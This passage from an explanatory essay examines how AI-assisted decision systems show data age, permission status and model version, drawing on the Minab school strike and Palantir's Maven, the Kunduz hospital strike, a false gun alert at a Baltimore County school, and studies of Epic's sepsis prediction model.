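The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, two or three years after the walls and entrances appeared. If both reports are right, the old image should already have shown a school. The greater problem would then be that the classification was made before the fence was built, and nobody reconsidered it when newer images arrived.

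A target record therefore has several ages, just as the weather mosaic does:

| Event | Date | Age at the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts classify the site as military | Before the fence of 2013–2016 | About ten years or more |
| A satellite takes the image that planners use | About 2019 | About seven years |
| An analyst notes changes at the site | 2019 | About seven years |
| Planning software receives the record | Before the attack | Not public, but probably much less |

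The label "Imagery: 2019" would have been accurate, but it would have made the judgement "naval base" look several years more recent than it was. A "Last reviewed" date would have been worse, because the reviews had left the old classification in place. Pilots needed only the observation time of the weather image, but planners needed both the date of the imagery and the date somebody had last checked what the school building was for.

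Old target data can still be correct. How long a record stays reliable depends on how quickly that kind of object changes. A runway or a dam can stay where it is for decades, a building's use can change faster than its outline, and a storm can cross an airfield in ten minutes.

### The strike

The attack came on the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The school was in session, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at around 10:45 a.m. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

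Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed, which the general prosecutor in Minab gave in early April, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports matching figures from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed witnesses: at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

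Earlier figures were higher. In March, Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175. Livingstone attributes a total of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, whereas Cohen quotes Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. Reports may have first used 168 for all the dead and later for the children alone. The prosecutor's list is the easiest to check because it breaks the total down, but it too comes from a government at war with the United States.

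### Who should have caught the error?

Central Command planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and rank targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The system listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and recommended it as a target for the first day.

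Cohen writes that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders approved strikes after bypassing warnings in critical databases that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the same CNN reporting and describes the warnings as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

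Bloomberg's sources describe a different mistake, in which some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The investigators could not say where this expectation came from. Staff who held it would have taken no warning from Maven to mean that the data were current, much as a 737 MAX pilot could take no "AOA DISAGREE" alert to mean that the vanes agreed.

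These accounts seem to conflict, since people who had seen a warning that a record was out of date would not need Maven to provide one. They could both be true if the warnings stayed in the database and were not copied into Maven with the records, so that planners who worked only in Maven saw no warning. A few commanders may also have seen the warnings and set them aside for the whole target list without their staff hearing of it. The remedy depends on which happened. If the warnings never reached Maven, engineers need to make sure they are copied with the records. If commanders set them aside, the software worked, and the problem is who may dismiss a warning and who is told afterwards.

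A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people who know the contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from the contract. If so, Palantir may be right about the contract, and some users may still have relied on a check that did not exist. A line on the screen such as "Maven has not checked the age of this record" would have been easy to add and would have corrected them.

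In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the analysts who build target lists. His sources say the site probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add them to the database. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Human reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, but without a comparison of old and new images they had little reason to doubt the record.

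Albergotti wrote in March, four months before Cohen's report and six months before Bloomberg's, so he could not consider what their sources said. The three accounts agree more than the headlines suggest. All three begin with people not correcting an old record, and they differ mainly over why nobody caught the error later. The New York Times's sources also thought in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and rushed planning.

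Other checks could have caught the error without any AI. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The sources did not know whether a review would have caught the error, but a warning about old data is of little use if nobody is free to follow it up.

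The United States had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Before the Minab strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, some staff made a similar assumption about a piece of software.

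### What is known about Claude's role

Early reports drew attention to Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, because Maven includes it. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly. Albergotti says it is used to scan and summarise documents. But The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

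None of these reports says that Claude proposed the school, summarised its record or saw the 2019 note. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that no available report establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had a role.

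If The Decoder's figure is right, the school could have been among Claude's suggestions, but this is only an inference from the total. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the record's history, showing when each person and program read or changed it. Even a model that summarised the file perfectly would have repeated the old classification unless it also had access to newer images, public sources or the analyst's note.

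### Changes to Maven and to Central Command's procedures

Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir had added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

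*Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting on 72news.ru, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks on what a building is used for. It also reports that some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of another such strike is still high.

Adding public data is probably the most useful change. A program that only reread the old target record would have found a consistent description of a naval base. A map or business directory that listed a school at the same coordinates would have contradicted that description. But public listings can also be out of date, so they need an observation date too.

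The new checks may make staff rely on Maven even more. Suppose that 100 records in a target list are out of date, and that human reviewers would find 90 of them and an automatic check would find 80. If the reviewers work as carefully as before and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about two bad records remain. If they leave the job to the software, 20 remain, compared with 10 if they had worked without it. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to catch stale data before it had this function, and they now have more reason to expect it.

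### A wrong age and an overridden warning

The pilots' label understated the data's age, so a pilot who checked it would have trusted the picture more. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a correct warning and went ahead. An accurate age label would have helped the pilots, but it would not have changed the commanders' decision if they already knew the data were old.

The age warnings may have been easy to dismiss because there were too many of them. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. When much of a database is that old, a warning on every old record gives users little information about any one of them. In Skitka's flight simulation, attaching "Verify" to every directive did not reduce errors.

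In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 500 carry an age warning. All 500 warnings are accurate because the data is old, but five of those targets are no longer military. A commander who ignores one warning at random has a 99% chance of approving a strike on a target that is still military, but one who ignores all 500 will approve five strikes on the wrong buildings.

If each check took 20 minutes, checking all 500 would take about 167 hours, or a little over four hours for 40 analysts. These figures are invented, and real checks may take much longer. But the sites were fixed and the United States chose when to attack, so its planners could have had more time than the crew of the Vincennes, who had minutes. Bloomberg's sources say the demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for finalising targets, which was a choice rather than a limit of the software.

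Planners with less time could start with the records that have a problem besides their age. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the record, planners would have seen evidence of what had changed along with the age warning. A conflict between the record and a public map would have had a similar effect. Perhaps 20 of the 500 targets would have had such a conflict, and 40 analysts could have checked them in 20 minutes. They would have missed any school that left no trace in notes or maps, but the Minab school had left several traces.

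A pilot can't order a newer mosaic, so the sensible response to an old one is to keep farther away from the storm. But Central Command could have looked at a newer satellite image, and even commercial images showed the walls and the playground. A useful warning would therefore have included the option to check a newer image: "Classified before 2016. No check of current use. Recent image available."

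Commanders need to be able to override such a warning, because sometimes no newer image exists and waiting is also risky. But an override shouldn't remove the warning for everyone else. According to Bloomberg, the people who traditionally handle a target include imagery specialists, lawyers and launch crews. If the record still showed that the data were old and who had approved the target without a new check, any of them could have asked for one.

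## Whether action is permitted: the Kunduz hospital and a school gun alert

Policy status can change while the evidence about a target stays the same. In October 2015, a US gunship crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the US military's list of places not to attack, but the crew did not have the list. Ten years later, an AI system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old's bag of Doritos for a gun. Human reviewers cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first police officer arrived, but officers still pointed guns at the teenager.

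### Permission is a decision

A detector cannot measure whether an action is permitted, but its score can be one input to that decision. If the rules allow an attack only when the probability of "hostile" is above 0.95, software can compare the score with that threshold. But a person chose the threshold and decided that the rule applies here, and can change either decision even if the score stays the same.

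An entry on a no-strike list combines a fact, that the building is a hospital, with a rule against attacking it. Under the law of war, a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack their enemy and ignore a warning to stop. The rule would then change, but the building would still have patients in it. A display should therefore show both the rule and the reason for it.

Policy status has at least five values:

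| Value | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Someone with authority has approved this action against this object | Act within the conditions of the approval |
| Prohibited | A rule or order forbids the action | Hold, or ask whoever can change the rule |
| Awaiting review | Someone has the request and has not decided | Wait, or press for a decision |
| Withdrawn | An earlier approval or alert no longer stands | Stop, and tell anyone who is acting on it |
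| Not checked | Nobody has compared this object with the rules | Check before acting |

The status "not checked" is the easiest to leave off a display, because there is no rule or decision to show. If a map marks prohibited buildings in red and leaves the rest plain, a building that someone has cleared looks the same as one that nobody has checked.

A display that marks an action as permitted should also show any limits on that permission. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems. Under the memo, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, and to give a signed explanation for every refusal. The memo is about approving equipment, not individual shots, but an approval to fire can have limits too. An operator who sees only "Approved"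 can't tell whether the approval expired an hour ago or was for a different building.

### The hospital at Kunduz

The Taliban captured most of Kunduz, a city of 300,000, on 28 September 2015. US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in the city. As the fighting worsened, MSF gave its locations to several US and Afghan commands, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) released the report in April 2016.

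On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned an operation against an Afghan intelligence service building that they believed the Taliban had occupied. They asked for air support, and the US sent an AC-130U, a large aircraft with side-firing cannon. It took off 69 minutes earlier than planned, which left the crew too little time to prepare, according to the Military.com report *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). On the way, a communications system failed, so the crew could not receive updates from several headquarters.

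General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, confirmed that the hospital was on the no-strike list. He said the crew could not access the list because the hurried launch left no time to load it into the aircraft's systems, the Press Herald reported.

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds at it over half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, and found that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the target was a hospital. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff, and says the attack lasted more than an hour.

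The hospital's status was "prohibited" at the headquarters that held the no-strike list and "not checked" in the aircraft. Without the list, the aircraft's systems could not mark any protected site, so the hospital looked the same to the crew as a building that somebody had checked and cleared.

### Permission for a different building

The intended target was about 400 metres from the hospital, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, explained at a press briefing in November 2015 how the crew confused the two.

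The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them, and moved about eight miles away, where their targeting sensors were less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from it. The crew looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description from the ground, and found the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the same coordinates directed the sensors to the right building, but by then the crew were relying on the description and did not go back to the coordinates.

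The aircrew had doubts and repeatedly asked the special forces team for confirmation, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), also from Military.com. But the controller on the ground, who directed the aircraft's fire, could not see the building. He could confirm the description he had received and pass on permission to attack the intelligence building. The crew then used that permission to attack the hospital. An approval on a display therefore needs to include the coordinates it covers, so that software can compare them with where the guns are pointing.

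Having the no-strike list on board would have helped only if the crew had looked up the building they were aiming at. The coordinates from the ground were for the intelligence building, so a search for that exact spot would not have found the hospital's entry.

Staff at the crew's headquarters at Bagram airfield could have made that check. Campbell said that about a minute before firing, the crew told headquarters that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates, so some radio contact had evidently survived the communications failure. The staff had the list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry.

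Software could make this comparison in well under a second, but its designer would have to choose how close counts as a match. Suppose a city has five protected sites per square kilometre, scattered at random. If the aim may be wrong by 300 metres, the program has to search a circle of 0.28 square kilometres, which contains an average of 1.4 protected sites. About three quarters of all targets would then trigger a warning, and crews would soon ignore it. With an error of 30 metres, only about 1.4% of targets would trigger one. The usefulness of a no-strike check therefore depends on positional uncertainty, even though the rules cannot be read from a position.

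Votel said the military would now require crews to have the list loaded before take-off. That is a clear improvement, but the copy can go out of date during the flight, since charities may report new locations every day in a battle like the one in Kunduz. A line such as "No-strike list: copied 18:00" would show the crew how old their copy is, and "No-strike list: not loaded" would have shown the gunship's crew why they saw no restrictions.

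U.S. Forces-Afghanistan mostly blamed leadership failures at many levels in the days and hours before the strike. Its recommendations include a written procedure for using the no-strike list and backup plans for communications failures. Staff at Bagram had both the list and the coordinates but missed the match, which suggests that a better display on the aircraft would not have been enough without someone responsible for the check.

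Stopping the attack was also slow. CENTCOM's summary puts the first shots at about 2:08 a.m. and MSF's first calls to US officials at about 2:19. The strike ended at about 2:38, so nearly two thirds of it came after the first call. At first it was unclear who was firing, and messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander realised what was happening. Red River Radio (2016) quotes the investigation's finding that several people's actions during this period were "inadequate".

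### A cancelled gun alert

In Baltimore County the decision to stop came within two minutes, but it did not reach everyone who needed it. The county's public schools use software from a company called Omnilert to look for guns in the video from more than 7,000 security cameras. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives this timeline:

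| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

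Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed a gun at him, ABC17 News reported. They searched him and found no weapon. He said he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out.

Omnilert expressed regret. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. Allen disagreed when police showed him the image. The company also told CNN that the process had worked as intended. That fairly describes the first two minutes, when the software flagged a possible gun and people corrected it.

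### Did the cancellation travel with the alert?

The cancellation accompanied the alert only inside Omnilert. The school system says that staff who are not reviewers receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The state's inspector general for education found that the principal had not seen the cancellation and had called the police about an alert that was no longer active, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. From that call on, people passed on the alert by word of mouth without the cancellation.

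The warning also lost its provenance on its way to the police. "A suspicious person with a weapon" sounds like something a witness saw. An officer who heard "unreviewed software alert" would have had good reason to be cautious, since the Baltimore Banner reports that the schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers arriving with guns drawn because of the Omnilert alert, but according to the official timeline, the alert reached the precinct through two conversations.

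The precinct sent officers even though the police department already had the information it needed. Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked at the department, and one of the three reviewers was the department's own facilitator.

Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that police defended their response and the superintendent defended the school system's use of the software. Most of the decisions are defensible when taken one at a time. A principal who believes there may be a gun outside the school should call the police, and officers who hear about a gun have to allow for the possibility that it is real. A rule against calling the police about a cancelled alert would be dangerous, because reviewers can also be wrong.

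The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts and train school executives and police on the procedure. With more recipients, it is more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. If each recipient independently misses 1% of cancellations, the chance that at least one person misses a given cancellation is about 14% with 15 recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁵) and about 5% with five. But a shorter list might leave out the principal, who may know that a team has just finished practice.

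School officials also promised retraining, according to The Baltimore Banner. Training may help people remember to look for a cancellation, but a better message would help even if they forgot. Instead of sending a second notification, the software could change the first one to "Cancelled 7:06: three reviewers saw no weapon." The reason matters because "cancelled" alone could also mean that the alert was a duplicate or that the police were already on their way.

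Phone calls need a different solution. The inspector general noted that the school system loses control of alerts once the police are involved. If each alert had a number, the principal could give it to the police, and the precinct could look up the alert's current status before or while officers drove to the school. Officers would still go if they had any other reason to believe there was a gun, but they would know that the reviewers had not seen one.

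### When an AI aid gives no answer

Suppose a crew asks an AI aid whether any restriction applies to a building, and the answer box stays empty. The aid may have searched the no-strike list and found no match, or found a partial match with too little confidence to report it. It may have failed to reach the list, or a rule may forbid it from answering this user.

A crew has 100 buildings to check, and ten of them are protected. The aid's search fails for 20% of buildings, whether or not they are protected, and the display leaves a building blank both when the search fails and when it finds nothing. The aid flags eight protected buildings and leaves 92 buildings blank, including the other two protected ones. To find those two, the crew would have to recheck all 92. If the display marked the failed searches "not checked", the crew would have to recheck only 20, and both protected buildings would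 be among them. This assumes that the list of protected buildings is complete. If it isn't, some buildings marked "no restriction found" will also be protected.

Crews can also misread a refusal such as "I can't help with that" because it doesn't show whether the rule behind it limits what the aid may disclose or what the crew may do. An aid might refuse to describe a building because the user lacks a security clearance, even though the crew is permitted to attack it. It might also answer every question about a building that nobody is permitted to attack.

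Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested ways for a chatbot to refuse requests in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*. One experiment covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that a policy forbids. People found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful than other styles. They generally liked refusals that redirected them to something the chatbot could do. The experiments measured opinions of the refusals, so they don't establish whether an explanation leads to better decisions. For a gunship crew, a pleasant redirection could be harmful if it left them unsure whether anyone had searched the list.

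Software can also separate refusals from other output. In August 2024 OpenAI added a refusal field to the responses that other companies' programs receive when they request data in a fixed format. A program can then detect a refusal instead of treating it as a faulty answer. But the operator benefits only if the display's developer includes that field in the display, and the field doesn't show whether the model consulted a particular database.

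Explaining a restriction in full could expose an informant or a secret patrol that it protects. A display can still show "Restricted: contact the duty officer" without giving the reason. This reveals that a restriction exists, which may itself be sensitive, but leaving the status blank could lead a crew to fire on the patrol.

### What the Pentagon requires of a display

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and semi-autonomous ones that attack only targets an operator has chosen. It sets three requirements for the operator's interface:

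- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions are theirs and which the system will perform.
- It must provide "transparent feedback on system status".
- It must give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three top officials must verify these points before the military puts the weapon into use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon also needs a new review if changes to its algorithms or intended targets take it substantially outside the earlier approval, so a software update can leave a fully working weapon without valid permission.

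These rules require less than the two incidents show is needed. The directive does not specifically require an interface to show a target's policy status, the age of the data or a classifier's confidence. A designer could reasonably count "no-strike list not loaded" as system status, but could also satisfy the wording with a light that shows the weapon is working. The directive separately requires data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", but does not require them to appear on the operator's screen.

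Its scope is also limited. It excludes unguided munitions, which probably include the gunship's shells, and systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover planning software such as Maven, which recommended the Minab school site as a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should change so that software which combines sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

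A written requirement also doesn't guarantee that developers follow it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects about separate principles for responsible AI. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

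The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in November 2026 that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*). At Kunduz, people made the decisions at every level, and the crew questioned the target before firing but lacked the information that would have settled their doubts.

The latest confirmed version of the directive dates from January 2023, and its interface requirements may since have changed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave that date for the latest update in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would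 reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

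## Which model produced the alert: sepsis prediction in hospitals

Under the Pentagon's directive, a large enough change to a weapon's software requires a new review, even if the weapon looks the same to its operator. Hospital software can also change without looking different to staff. Four large US health systems replaced the model behind their sepsis alerts but changed nothing else about how staff worked with them, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The new model was more accurate, but what clinicians had learned about the old alerts might no longer apply.

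Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore use software to monitor patients for early signs.

### What a sepsis alert shows

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, makes a sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues call perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts clinicians to consider treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of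 Sepsis*). The score is not a probability, so 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

A clinician can't tell from a score of 30 alone how worried to be. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of the four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A score of 30 is more than twice the threshold in Michigan but below it in Atlanta, although both health systems ran version 2 of the same model. To interpret the score, clinicians would also need to know the model's version, which patients' records it was trained on, how it performed in tests at their own hospital, and when it last changed.

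Epic's customers can read about the model's accuracy and training on a company website, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But a nurse at a bedside would have to find the right document and check that it describes the version the hospital is running.

### The 2021 validation

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using version 1 when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined the records of 27,697 adults across 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

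The researchers measured the model's discrimination with the usual metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect model.

With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases, so the model identified one patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics for every 38 patients it flagged.

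Epic had reported much better performance, partly because it defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. A hospital that saw only Epic's accuracy figure would not have known that it was based on billing codes.

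### The same model with different patients

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day.

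Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients triggered an alert each day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the hospitals had only 6,634 patients, but 1,363 triggered an alert, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct, but 43% more alerts would have added to the staff's work even if they all were.

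Staff needed to know that nobody had tested the model on patients like these. A version label would not have shown this, because the model was the same before and after the first case. A line such as "Last tested on patients from before March 2020" would have given staff a reason for doubt, and a graph of daily alerts would have shown the change as it happened.

Patients and treatments also change more gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and used on patients from 2017–2019. Out of 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had among patients from 2008–2010. Staff on any one shift probably wouldn't notice that difference, so the date of the training data can be useful even without a dramatic change.

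### Two versions in use at once

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Version 1 uses a regression with fixed weights, while version 2 combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1. A doctor who moves between hospitals could therefore encounter two very different models from the same company.

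Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits. Version 2 triggered the real alerts while version 1 ran silently in the background. The newer version did better at every site and every threshold. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, and Tuttle and colleagues tested it at three other hospitals in the Boston area, without local training:

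| Test | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not locally trained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

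The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses a different definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same scores against three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The number of sepsis cases in their 198,494 visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

As in the 2026 evaluations, version 2 outperformed version 1 in an earlier study. Dutta and colleagues report that in 2025, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1 in an emergency department. The evidence that version 2 is better is therefore strong, but most of its alerts are still false. None of the three 2026 evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives.

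These figures also make the alerts look better than they would to a nurse on a ward. Most evaluations use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Tuttle and colleagues also checked each hour whether a patient with a high recent score developed sepsis in the next eight hours. On this measure the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Their paper is a preprint and covers only the version without local training. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for the next eight hours with a locally trained model. The hospitals and methods also differed, so local training may explain only part of the gap, but the gap suggests that the label "version 2" is not specific enough. The display or the record behind it needs to distinguish the standard model from one that a hospital has trained itself.

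### What users learn, and what an update changes

People who use a model for months learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software is 95% accurate at predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. She learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so her trust in its predictions for them is now misplaced.

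They tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI assistant called Marvin suggested an answer. A worker who accepted a right answer earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong answer lost 16 cents. Workers could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing gained or lost. Marvin was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average:

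0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per object

A worker who had learned the pattern would accept only the right answers and earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, it made errors only on objects it had misjudged before. For others, it also made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly. The update improved the first group's results, but the second group did worse than workers would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

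The payments show how large the effect could be. Suppose that all the errors after the update fall on objects where Marvin used to be right, and a worker keeps following the old pattern. The worker accepts 80% of the answers, of which 65 percentage points are right and 15 are wrong:

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

Marvin is more accurate than before, but the worker's earnings have fallen by 94%. This is the worst case. In the experiment, performance stabilised again after the disruption.

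Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The new models were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Real updates may change a model less, since few developers start from 200 examples.

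Developers can improve compatibility by changing what the model learns to minimise. The usual training method minimises a loss, *L*, which grows with the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

*L*c = *L* + *λD*

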